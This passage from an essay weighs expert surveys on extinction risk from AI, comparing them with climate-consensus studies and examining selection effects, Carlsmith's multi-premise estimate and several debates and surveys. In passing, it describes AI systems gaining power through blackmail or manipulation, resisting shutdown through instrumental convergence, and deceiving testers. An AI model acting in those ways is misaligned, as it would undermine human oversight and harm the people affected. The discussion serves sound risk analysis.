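0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05,

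or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%. Carlsmith had never treated the original figure as precise, and found that low and high guesses for the premises moved the total between about 1% and 40%.

The Royal Society mathematicians have evidence about part of premise 1 in the table, since research is one of the tasks it mentions. Even if that premise were now certain, Carlsmith's original total would rise only from 5% to 8%. Doubling the probability of premise 5, which is mostly about security and politics, would double the total. To reach 60% from these six premises, someone would need to give them about 92% each on average. The Chalmers professors may have had other routes in mind, but anyone who reaches 60% through these premises has to be confident about politics as well as technology.

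An expert who found strong evidence against any one premise could bring the overall probability close to zero, but this is hard to do because a premise can come true in several ways. Eric Xing, whose doubts about an AI-designed plague draw on biology as well as computer science, has the kind of cross-field training Ballantyne recommends. But Carlsmith lists many other ways AI systems might gain power, including blackmail, political manipulation and selling useful services, so ruling out the plague would lower the probability of premise 5 without disproving it.

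Researchers can divide the argument further. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to narrower claims, including the claim that some AI systems will be aware of whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test existing systems for that awareness, which gives them some of the feedback they can't get from extinction itself.

### Putting the answers back together

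Even if the best-qualified people supplied all six numbers, none of them would be an expert on the result of multiplying them. Whoever multiplies the numbers has to judge whether they are consistent with each other, which they may not be if the experts answered separately.

Suppose an argument has three premises, and the world is equally likely to be dangerous or forgiving. Each premise has a 90% chance of being true in a dangerous world and a 10% chance in a forgiving one. Three experts who each consider one premise alone would correctly give it a 50% chance, and multiplying their answers gives 12.5%. But the chance that all three premises are true is 36.5%, because they tend to be true together.

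Conditional questions solve this problem in principle. The second expert should assume that the first premise is true and answer 82%, because that premise makes a dangerous world more likely. The third should assume the first two and answer 89%. Multiplying 50%, 82% and 89% gives the right probability that all three premises are true. Carlsmith uses conditional premises but warns that people may not adjust their answers enough for the earlier ones.

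The number of premises can also distort the result. Someone who won't go above 90% on any premise can give a six-premise argument at most 53%, and a twelve-premise argument at most 28%. A catastrophe could also happen even if some premises were false, so Carlsmith treats the product of the probabilities as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for similar scenarios that the premises leave out.

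Carlsmith replies that asking for a single number can also mislead, because it can hide how many separate things have to go wrong. As a check, the report also gives a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. This is only weakly reassuring, since Carlsmith deliberately kept the two sets of numbers consistent. The stronger reply is that some questions have many parts, and a person who answers in one step still has to judge all of them, only less visibly.

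Nobody needs contributory expertise in all six areas for the work to be divided this way. But a political scientist assessing premise 5 needs interactional expertise in machine learning to understand the claims about the machines in premises 1 to 4. Whoever combines the assessments needs some interactional expertise in every field involved.

Experts can learn some of this from each other. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a 2026 MIT study whose 272 participants included AI researchers, policy advisers and governance specialists. They rated 24 kinds of AI risk anonymously over three rounds, and could revise their answers after reading each other's reasoning. They judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Losses of more than $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe, so the figures are weak evidence about extinction.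 Sharing reasons can help an economist take account of what a security specialist knows, but it also makes their answers less independent.

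## Specialists who publish on the risk

No one is an expert on every part of a technology risk, but some people study it for a living and publish what they find. The case for giving their opinion the most weight has four premises:

1. Publishing specialists know the evidence on the risk better than other people do.
2. Other specialists check their work and can make a name by exposing its mistakes.
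3. If the risk were imaginary, some specialists would therefore have found out and said so.
4. Nearly all specialists agree that the risk is real.

If all this is true, specialists would be unlikely to agree on a false claim, so their agreement is strong evidence. *Who Speaks for Science?* summarises a similar test that Oreskes has defended, in which a credible claim reflects a consensus among people with the relevant expertise, in a community diverse enough for its members to correct each other's biases.

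Specialists who publish and agree with each other can still be unreliable. Homeopaths know the literature on homeopathic remedies, publish in journals that other homeopaths review, and almost all believe that the remedies work, but their reviewers share the belief that needs checking. So the case for trusting a field's specialists depends mostly on whether they would find out if they were wrong.

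### Surveys of climate scientists

Climate science is the strongest case for trusting specialists who publish on the risk. For a study published in 2009, Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman, then at the University of Illinois at Chicago, invited 10,257 Earth scientists to take a two-minute online survey, and 3,146 completed it. The main question was whether human activity is a significant contributing factor in changing average global temperatures.

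Ten years later, Myers, Doran and colleagues repeated the survey in *Consensus revisited* (2021), sending 10,929 invitations and receiving 2,780 responses. They asked a more demanding question, whether the Earth is warming *mostly* because of human activity.

| Group | Agreed, survey published in 2009 | Agreed, 2019 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Economic geologists | 47% | 84% |
| Meteorologists | 64% | 91% |
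| All respondents | 82% | 91% |
| Climate specialists | 97% | 99% |

In the earlier survey, specialists were respondents who named climate science as their field and had published more than half of their recent peer-reviewed papers on climate change. Only 79 qualified, and 75 of the 77 who answered the question said yes. Counting the two missing answers as dissent would lower agreement from 97% to 95%. Myers and colleagues counted publications themselves rather than relying on self-reports, and confirmed 153 respondents as climate experts. All of those with at least 20 climate papers from 2015 to 2019 agreed that humans are the main cause.

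Economic geologists, who study deposits worth mining or drilling, were the most sceptical group both times. But LSU's *How has scientific agreement on the anthropogenic nature of climate change evolved* highlights how much their views shifted in ten years. The wider discipline came to agree with the specialists, as one would expect if the specialists had understood the evidence sooner. However, some of the geologists may have deferred to their colleagues, so the shift does not independently confirm the specialists' view.

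The specialists were less sure in 1991, when Gallup asked members of two American scientific societies whether human-induced warming was already happening. Among those researching global warming, 67% said yes, compared with 66% of the whole sample. People who would endorse the theory whatever the evidence would presumably have endorsed it then too. The later surveys used different wording, but the change over time is a good reason to think the specialists were responding to evidence.

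Surveys miss experts who don't respond. *Expert Credibility in Climate Change* (Anderegg, Prall and colleagues, 2010) relied on public statements instead. The study classified 1,372 researchers by whether they were convinced that humans had caused much of the recent warming. These researchers had signed statements about climate change or contributed to the 2007 physical-science report of the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Among the 200 who had published most on climate, 97–98% were convinced. According to The Journalist's Resource, about 80% of the unconvinced researchers had published fewer than 20 climate papers, compared with under 10% of the convinced ones.

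Critics objected that the study counted IPCC authors as convinced without asking them. Anderegg and colleagues replied that only one of the 619 contributors had signed a sceptical statement, while 117 had signed one on the other side. Leaving IPCC authorship out of the analysis gave similar results.

Other researchers read the abstracts of 11,944 papers on global warming or global climate change published between 1991 and 2011. Of the 4,014 that took a position on the cause, 97.1% accepted that humans were responsible. The economist Richard Tol objected to setting aside the papers that took no position. Counting them as not endorsing human causation lowers support to about 33%. In 2016, researchers who had carried out several of the consensus studies answered that modern papers on plate tectonics seldom affirm that theory either, and nobody concludes that their writers doubt it. The same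 researchers put agreement among publishing climate scientists at 90–100%, depending on the question, the date and the sample.

### Whether the definition is circular

If journals reject papers by dissenters, defining experts as people who publish guarantees that most experts will agree. The 97% figure would then partly measure which papers editors accept.

Anderegg and colleagues answered that nobody had produced data to support this charge. They had counted publications with Google Scholar, which includes journals open to sceptical papers. One of them had also compared people's training, which no journal editor controls. In a sample of the unconvinced group, 30% had no documented doctorate in a natural science, against an estimated 5% in a sample of mainstream climate researchers. Nearly half of the others in the unconvinced sample worked mainly in geology. This difference in training gives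 another explanation for why the unconvinced group published so much less on climate, though it doesn't prove that reviewers treated both groups fairly.

Some dissenters did publish. The World Economic Forum's *The 3% of scientific papers that deny climate change?* (2017) describes how the atmospheric scientist Katharine Hayhoe and colleagues tried to replicate 38 peer-reviewed papers that rejected human-caused warming. They found an error in every one, and correcting the errors brought the results into line with the consensus. The corrected results count against the dissenting papers, rather than the mere presence of errors, because an equally thorough search of 38 mainstream papers would probably find errors in some of those too.

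The definition of a specialist would be circular if it mentioned what researchers had concluded. Tol's lowest figure for agreement, 7%, has this fault because it comes from a group selected for being unconvinced. Definitions based on a person's subject avoid this fault, though they can still be too narrow. An *Addendum* to a later comparison of climate scientists and contrarians explains that the researchers counted only citations to papers matching a search for climate terms, so an accomplished meteorologist might not qualify. Some of Anderegg's critics wanted to count only researchers who work on detecting human influence on the climate. Anderegg and colleagues replied that this would greatly shrink the convinced group and leave almost nobody in the unconvinced one.

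Outsiders still have to decide whether to trust the signs of expertise. Anderson argues in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* that anyone with an ordinary education and web access can easily judge this for global warming. *Taking responsibility for health in an epistemically polluted environment*, however, argues that ordinary people know that universities compete for funding and that peer reviewers have biases, but can't tell whether these problems are bad enough to make the experts unreliable.

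### What climate scientists could check

Peer review in climate science is much stronger evidence than it would be if climate scientists had only each other's arguments to review. They measure temperatures, sea levels and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, and a researcher who gets a measurement wrong can expect another team to notice.

The evidence also comes from sources that are unlikely to share an error. Anderegg and colleagues point out that much of the most convincing evidence comes from the physics of the greenhouse effect, which scientists understood long before anyone detected human influence in temperature records. Ecologists have since found signs of that influence in plants and animals, including species moving towards the poles, a shift that faulty weather stations could not cause.

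Some predictions of the theory that carbon dioxide is warming the climate could easily have failed. A brighter sun would warm both the lower and upper atmosphere, whereas extra carbon dioxide should warm the lower and cool the upper. Instruments have recorded the second pattern. If both layers had warmed, that would have been a serious problem for the theory, and any climate scientist could have published the finding.

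A well-tested consensus can still be wrong. Aarstad objected that the dominant view among climate scientists might eventually prove mistaken. In *Reply to Aarstad*, Anderegg, Prall and Harold (2010) answered that it is more useful to think about confidence in terms of managing risk than to wait to find out who was right. A government deciding whether to build sea walls, for example, has to use the best evidence available now.

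All these surveys asked what caused the warming that thermometers had already recorded. Climate scientists could agree on the cause and still disagree about how many people the warming will kill. The dispute over AI is closer to the second question, because it concerns the size of a harm that has not happened.

### What AI safety specialists believe

AI safety specialists probably know the arguments about extinction better than anyone else, and they can check each other's experiments on existing models. But they can't measure how far the world is from losing control of AI, and they disagree about the risk.

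In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders in the field, surveyed attendees. The 59 who allowed publication of their answers gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

The question behind the 25% covered every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, and did not mention AI, though people may cite the figure as the risk from AI. Most of the published comments were about AI or technology more broadly, so AI probably accounts for much of the total, but nobody can say how much. Respondents also read "disempowerment" differently. One would not count a future in which AI systems were in charge but human preferences still had a major influence. Another put extinction alone below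 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

Different expectations about when highly capable AI will arrive explain little of the disagreement about risk. Respondents who expected it sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, which would account for about 6% of the variance.

All 59 respondents put the risk at 5% or more. This is much weaker evidence of consensus among AI researchers than the same result from a random sample would be, because few people who think the danger is negligible would be invited to such an event or accept an invitation.

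Earlier surveys of safety specialists show how much the estimates depend on who replies. In 2021, 44 people working on long-term AI questions estimated the chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median was 30% and the mean was about 40%. Another survey from around that time asked 75 people about the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI in any way, including deliberate misuse. The median was 10% and the mean 23%, both lower than in the first survey even though the question covered more causes.

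Part of the difference probably came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism. A MIRI employee ran the survey of 44. At least five of the respondents also worked at MIRI, and their median answer was 70%. In the survey of 75, only one respondent named MIRI as an employer. Among the 44, excluding MIRI's staff and everyone who gave no affiliation lowers the mean from about 40% to 28%.

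The survey of 75 may also have made low answers seem more normal by having respondents choose from a list of probabilities with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. Both surveys are now only of historical interest, since the respondents were judging much weaker AI than exists today.

### A wider panel of risk specialists

The MIT study of 272 participants recruited more broadly than any of these surveys. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, defined experts as people with substantial knowledge, professional experience or research contributions concerning harms from AI. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk, so some of them may never have published on the subject.

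The researchers invited 826 people from their own database or on the recommendation of other participants, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other participants came through professional networks and a public form on which people could nominate themselves. The study used the Delphi method, which surveys people in repeated anonymous rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed them all.

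For each risk they knew about, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the following five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. Participants answered once assuming that governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks, and again assuming that they took practical, cost-effective ones.

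| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, no new measures | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons or cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between AI developers or countries | 16.6% | 7% |

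These figures are averages of individual estimates. They can't be added up because the risks overlap. For example, one attack with an AI-designed virus could count under several of them.

Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced much lower probabilities, 0.01–0.35% by 2030. The tournaments used a different threshold and different participants, so the gap does not show which group was better calibrated.

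Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who nominate themselves for such a survey may be more worried than experts in general. Their participants had no established record of accurate forecasts, and they rated only the risks in their own areas, which might be the ones that worried them most. For at least one risk, though, the experts who knew more about it were not more alarmed. Unsafe reliance on AI came eighth when all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, but only 20th in the severity ratings by those with relevant knowledge.

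### Specialists in present harms

The 24 risks in the MIT study include discrimination and loss of privacy. Researchers who specialise in harms like these often describe their field as AI ethics. Many of them want regulators to concentrate on biased decisions, surveillance and the companies responsible, and worry that talk of extinction takes attention and money away from people whom AI is already harming. AI safety specialists reply that even a small chance of human extinction is worth a great deal of effort to prevent, and that some policies, such as independent testing before release, would help with both present harms and extinction risk.

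Specialists in present harms can often test their claims much as climate scientists do. Someone who suspects that a face-recognition system is biased can run it on thousands of photographs and count the errors for each skin colour, which will show if the suspicion is wrong. Their agreement on this question therefore deserves a lot of weight, and a safety specialist who dismisses the problem without looking at the results is making a judgement outside their expertise.

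It is less clear whether their opinion on extinction deserves the same weight. Most have not published on that risk, so the strict test that Oreskes applied to climate dissenters would exclude them. The test is harder to defend here because nobody has a tested way of estimating the chance of extinction from AI, whereas climate specialists had ways of answering the question from which the test excluded economic geologists. The test also excludes people who looked at the arguments, found them weak and went to work on something else.

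Researchers who study present harms also have knowledge relevant to the extinction argument. Carlsmith's argument depends partly on whether people correct dangerous systems in time. Someone who has reported faulty systems to companies for ten years has seen how often the companies fix them and how long regulators take to act. That experience is evidence on the question, even if the researcher has never written about superhuman machines.

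Including more kinds of specialist changes which dangers rank highest. The MIT panel put the chance of catastrophe, even with practical measures in place, at 12% for environmental harm and 11% for inequality and unemployment, close to its figure for dangerous capabilities. The people at the summit most wanted more work on preventing a small group from using AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 favoured devoting more resources to it. The MIT panel also ranked concentration of power high, so two differently recruited groups partly agree on that danger, although the MIT category also includes the unequal sharing of AI's benefits.

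### Whether AI safety is a closed culture

In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues criticised AI safety as a community that sustains itself through its own web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They also said its moral convictions and claims to knowledge had become hard to separate. If they are right, safety specialists may agree partly because they read the same authors and work with people who already accept the main conclusions.

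One critic of the summit survey described something similar on a small scale, saying that the organisers chose guests partly because they shared a set of ideas, had them read essays by prominent people who held those ideas, polled them, and then presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. One of the organisers replied that many guests had probably answered before reading the essays and had thought about the questions long before the event. This is a fair answer about the essays, but it doesn't address the choice of guests. Another critic named at least five schools of thought on extinction-level risks and doubted that a gathering like this represented the leading thinkers in each.

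But every specialism, including climate science, has its own conferences, funders and admired figures. Describing a community's habits does not show that its conclusions are false. Safety specialists also disagree openly about important questions. Some people at the summit thought researchers could make AI systems reliably follow human intentions, while others thought current systems already fail in ways that would be disastrous in more powerful ones. On Dellsén's argument, this disagreement counts against simple conformity, but it gives weaker support to the belief that the danger is serious, because hardly anyone at the summit disputed that belief.

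The criticism is weaker against experiments than against forecasts. When a safety researcher reports that a model deceived its testers, a sceptic with access to the same model can repeat the test without sharing the researcher's views about the future. No such check is possible for an estimate that humanity has a 25% chance of losing control by 2100. One way to judge how well the community corrects itself is to see whether its members lower their estimates when a colleague finds that a feared behaviour is rarer than they had thought.

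## Whether specialists learned their view or brought it with them

The main objection to relying on specialists is that few people spend a career on a danger they think is imaginary, so a survey of safety specialists could find almost unanimous worry even if none of them had learned anything on the job.

Believing in something before studying it is not a fault in itself. Nearly everyone who studies earthquakes believed in them beforehand. The objection matters when people outside the field dispute its central belief and specialists would not find out through their daily work if that belief were wrong.

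### Why most philosophers of religion believe in God

The same problem is clearer in philosophy of religion, where about 70% of specialists accept or lean towards theism, compared with only 16% of all philosophers. In *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, De Cruz (2018) asked 139 philosophers of religion why they had entered the field and how their beliefs had changed.

The most common reason for entering the field was religious identity or experience, which 36% mentioned, or 44% if those who mentioned a religious upbringing are included. A third cited philosophical interest, and only 7% wanted to defend or spread their religion. Some atheists also had personal reasons. One had lost her faith during a first-year philosophy course and had been trying ever since to understand what happened.

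Seventeen respondents had gone from belief to non-belief, and 13 had gone the other way. De Cruz points out that former believers make up about a third of the atheists and agnostics, while former non-believers make up only 13% of the theists. These shares are based on what people believe now, so they don't establish that studying the arguments turns people into atheists, though they may seem to. If everyone else had always held their present view, the respondents' starting points were as follows.

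| | Theist now | Atheist or agnostic now | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believer at first | 74 | 12 | 86 |
| Non-believer at first | 11 | 21 | 32 |
| Total | 85 | 33 | 118 |

Only 14% of the original believers lost their belief, while 34% of the original non-believers gained one. This suggests that studying the arguments turns people into theists, but it doesn't settle whether specialists learned their view or brought it with them, because De Cruz could survey only people who were still in the field. Non-believers who found the arguments for God weak may have moved to another subject, while converts had a new reason to stay. Some respondents had also changed their minds as undergraduates, before they specialised.

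Of these 118 specialists, 86 were believers at first and 85 are theists now, so changes of mind did almost nothing to create the theist majority. Most of them brought their belief with them. They may still be right, but an outsider shouldn't treat the size of the majority as a result of studying religion.

### Selection in both directions

Fear of a technology can also keep people out of the field that builds it. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, suggest that career choices may bias AI researchers towards low estimates of the danger. Someone who expects AI to end in disaster has a good reason not to build it, although some worried people do join AI companies hoping to make the systems safer.

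An invented example shows how strongly career choices can sort people by the views they already hold. Suppose 1,000 computer science graduates have all seen the same evidence, and 100 of them think AI is very dangerous. Of those 100, 30 go into AI safety and 10 take jobs building AI. Of the other 900, 9 go into safety and 270 take jobs building it. Then 77% of the safety specialists will think AI is very dangerous, compared with fewer than 4% of the builders, although nobody has learned anything since graduating.

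If the graduates would have held the same opinions and taken the same jobs whether or not AI was dangerous, neither percentage is evidence about the danger. Anyone who dismisses safety specialists for this reason should dismiss the builders' confidence too.

### Four tests

The two percentages in that example can't reveal whether people learned their views or brought them along. For that, an outsider needs to know how opinions changed over time. Four kinds of evidence would help:

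1. *Views at entry.* If specialists were as worried before they studied the risk as they are now, studying it did not make them worried.
2. *Changes of mind.* Researchers should count the people who became more worried and those who became less worried, and ask why. Famous converts are a poor substitute, because journalists notice them and overlook people who quietly changed their minds the other way.
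3. *Departures.* If people who stop believing in a danger also stop working on it, the remaining specialists will agree more and more even if the evidence is getting weaker.
4. *Assigned exposure.* When researchers use a lottery to decide who studies the arguments, earlier beliefs can't explain why one group ends up more worried than the other.

Whether specialists learned their view depends on what they believed before they first met the arguments for it, not on what they believed when they entered the field. A student might come across the arguments about AI risk at nineteen, find them convincing and choose a career in safety as a result. This person would already be worried on the first day of work, but would have learned the view from those arguments.

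Even assigned exposure can show only that the arguments persuade people. It can't show that they are correct, since people can also learn mistakes.

### Whether sceptics have heard the arguments

If safety specialists have learned something that other AI researchers haven't, researchers who know the specialists' ideas should be more worried than those who don't. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for this pattern among 111 AI experts, of whom about two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety specialists. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.)

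One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Neither a system for cutting a factory's electricity bill nor one for winning at chess can reach its goal after someone shuts it down. If the idea is right, even a system with a harmless goal could have a reason to resist human control.

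Only 21% of the experts said they knew this concept well or fairly well. The paper's abstract gives this figure as the share who "had heard of" it, but that share must be larger, because another 16% knew a little about it. The remaining 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it.

The experts who knew least about AI safety concepts were also the least concerned. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with agreeing that catastrophic risks "are generally overstated", which would account for about 5% of the variation in answers. The gap was easier to see for scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among experts familiar with it, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

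Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it. That may be true, but worried people also have more reason to read about AI safety. The sample included about ten safety specialists, most of them from a fellowship programme in Cambridge, who would know the vocabulary and be worried in any case. A fairer test of Field's suggestion would leave them out. Field also warns that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply, and only about 10% of those invited replied.

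Experts can also know an idea without knowing the technical term for it. About half of the experts agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, but far fewer knew the term. Similarly, philosophers who can define "hypostatic union", the doctrine that Christ is both fully human and fully divine, are probably more likely to be Christians. It wouldn't follow that the others are atheists because they haven't heard of Christianity.

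### A striking result that doesn't add up

The 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), seems to show a much stronger effect. Respondents were asked how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. According to one table, 71% of those who had thought about them "a lot" or "a great deal" put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought about them little or very little.

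These figures conflict with others in the same paper. The first two rows below come from that table and the last two from the next one.

| | Thought little | Thought a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Gave "extremely good" more than 10% | 68% | 41% |
| Gave "extremely bad" more than 10% | 34% | 71% |
| Median for "extremely good" | 10% | 15% |
| Median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% |

If 71% of a group gave answers above 10%, the group's median must also be above 10%, not 5%. The group percentages also don't fit the overall total. The 71% would be about 790 of the 1,113 people who had thought a lot about the subject, and the 34% about 210 of the 621 who had thought little, or 1,000 in total. But only 38% of all 2,704 respondents, or about 1,030, gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 10%. That leaves about 30 of the other 970 respondents, or 3%. Those 970 had presumably thought about the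 subject a moderate amount, so their figure should be between 34% and 71%.

An accidental swap of the two percentages for people who had thought a lot could explain all of this. In that case, 71% would belong to extremely good outcomes and 41% to extremely bad ones. The figures for extremely bad outcomes would then be 41% and 34%, with the overall 38% between them, as it should be. The medians would also fit if the table counted answers of exactly 10%. This is a guess, but Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised answers, so a recount could settle it.

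For now, the 71% figure is not safe to use. On separate questions about extinction, the median answer was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the subject and 5% among those who had thought little about it. That difference is in the same direction but much smaller. Grace and colleagues add that even a real difference would be hard to interpret, since people may think a lot about the subject because it worries them.

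### Eight weeks of argument

Observing how the same people respond to new arguments gives better evidence than comparing different people. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the project an adversarial collaboration, meaning that opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

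The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The institute found the concerned participants partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The two sides debated online for eight weeks and held video calls in pairs, where participants had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31.

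Both sides estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse of the population or the economy lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose by a fifth and the concerned group's fell by a fifth, but the concerned group's median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Much of this movement had little to do with the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and politicians were starting to pay attention. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered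 them. One more sceptic changed an estimate only to correct a typing error.

By the end, each side could describe the other's best arguments well. So unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain why these sceptics were unworried, though it may help explain the views of the experts in Field's survey. But the institute had chosen people who were unlikely to change their minds. The sceptics had already spent months in a tournament that covered AI risk and had still given estimates below 1%, so sceptics who were easier to persuade had probably been excluded. The project is better evidence about people with settled views than about what most researchers would think after 80 hours of study.

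Some of the remaining disagreement went well beyond AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and took as its starting point the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. People could easily have held these assumptions before they thought about AI, so both sides probably brought part of their view with them.

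The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a median chance of 30% that AI would severely harm humanity in that time, and the concerned group gave 40%. Severe harm included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. The concerned group gave a median year of 2045 for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the sceptics gave 2450.

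Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants which future events would change their minds. For each group, one of the most informative events was whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a shift among trusted peers would be a sign of surprising new evidence. But we would expect the same result if people were simply following their group.

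### An evening at Harvard

Newcomers may be easier to persuade than people with settled views. In March 2026 Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments and drawing out the case for the danger, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered the same survey before and after.

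Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
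| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

We would expect this pattern if people were learning from the arguments, because only the newcomers had not heard them before. But a good speaker might move newcomers just as far towards a false conclusion. The self-described experts may have recognised weak points that others missed, but only two of them changed their answers, which is too few to support any explanation.

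The study had no comparison group, and one of its two authors was the speaker. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and may have felt some pressure to agree with it. Before the event, people who knew the arguments well were no more worried than those who didn't, whereas in Field's survey they were more worried. That may be because newcomers who weren't already worried didn't attend. Testing a second audience with an equally skilled sceptic would show how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from the occasion.

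### Leaving exposure to chance

Field's survey included an experiment in which a computer randomly gave each participant one of four texts. Three were warnings, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about preventing AI misuse that didn't mention extinction. Participants rated their agreement with the same nine statements before and after reading.

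Participants' answers shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and very different texts had similar effects. Reading for less than five minutes is a weak test of what years of study might do. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect.

In a longer experiment, training programmes in AI safety could hold a lottery among similarly promising applicants and question winners and losers before the course and again five years later, including those who had since left the field. If the winners ended up more worried than the losers, their earlier beliefs could not explain the difference, but the influence of people they met on the course still might. It would therefore help to ask the winners which arguments had changed their minds and to see whether sceptics found the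 same arguments hard to answer.

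## The wider discipline

AI safety attracts people who are already worried about AI. One way to avoid this bias is to survey all AI researchers. Few of them can have entered the field out of concern about a danger to humanity, since most don't work on that danger. They know how the technology works, so most of them should notice if a warning rests on an elementary technical mistake. And surveyors who write to every recent author at the leading conferences can't hand-pick people with the opinions they want.

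Survey respondents also can't select themselves as freely as an audience does. Kestin and Soares adapted their question for the Harvard audience from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The audience, which had come to hear about extinction, gave an average of 50.5% before the talk, while the researchers had given 16.2%. Two years of progress in AI and slightly different wording may explain some of the gap, but Kestin and Soares also attribute it to who chose to attend.

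The objection to asking the whole discipline is that most of its members have never studied the question. Grace and colleagues, who ran the 2023 survey, warn that their respondents, though experts in AI research, might lack forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors. When asked how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, about 23% of respondents chose one of the two lowest options, the lower of which had the example "I can't remember thinking about this."

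Asking the wider discipline for the probability of extinction is a bit like asking every doctor in a hospital about a rare tropical disease. They all know more medicine than the patient does, but most last thought about that disease as students. Nearly all of them could still reject a newspaper's claim that the disease turns people's blood green.

Katja Grace defends the survey similarly in AI Impacts' FAQ. People have often assumed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, which would be a good reason for everyone else to relax if true. A survey can show that the assumption is false even if its numbers are poor forecasts.

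### Four rounds of the same survey

Grace has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2016 round had 352 respondents. The 2022 round had 738 and covered authors at only two conferences. In both, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that high-level machine intelligence would have "extremely bad" long-run effects.

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from papers at six venues and found working email addresses for 18,459. Their invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". They offered $50 to one small pilot group and nothing to another. The paid group replied at a much higher rate, so the researchers offered everyone $50. The questionnaire took about 16 minutes, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%.

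As in Müller and Bostrom's survey, all respondents divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence. The term here meant machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Each respondent also received one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

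| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causing extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |

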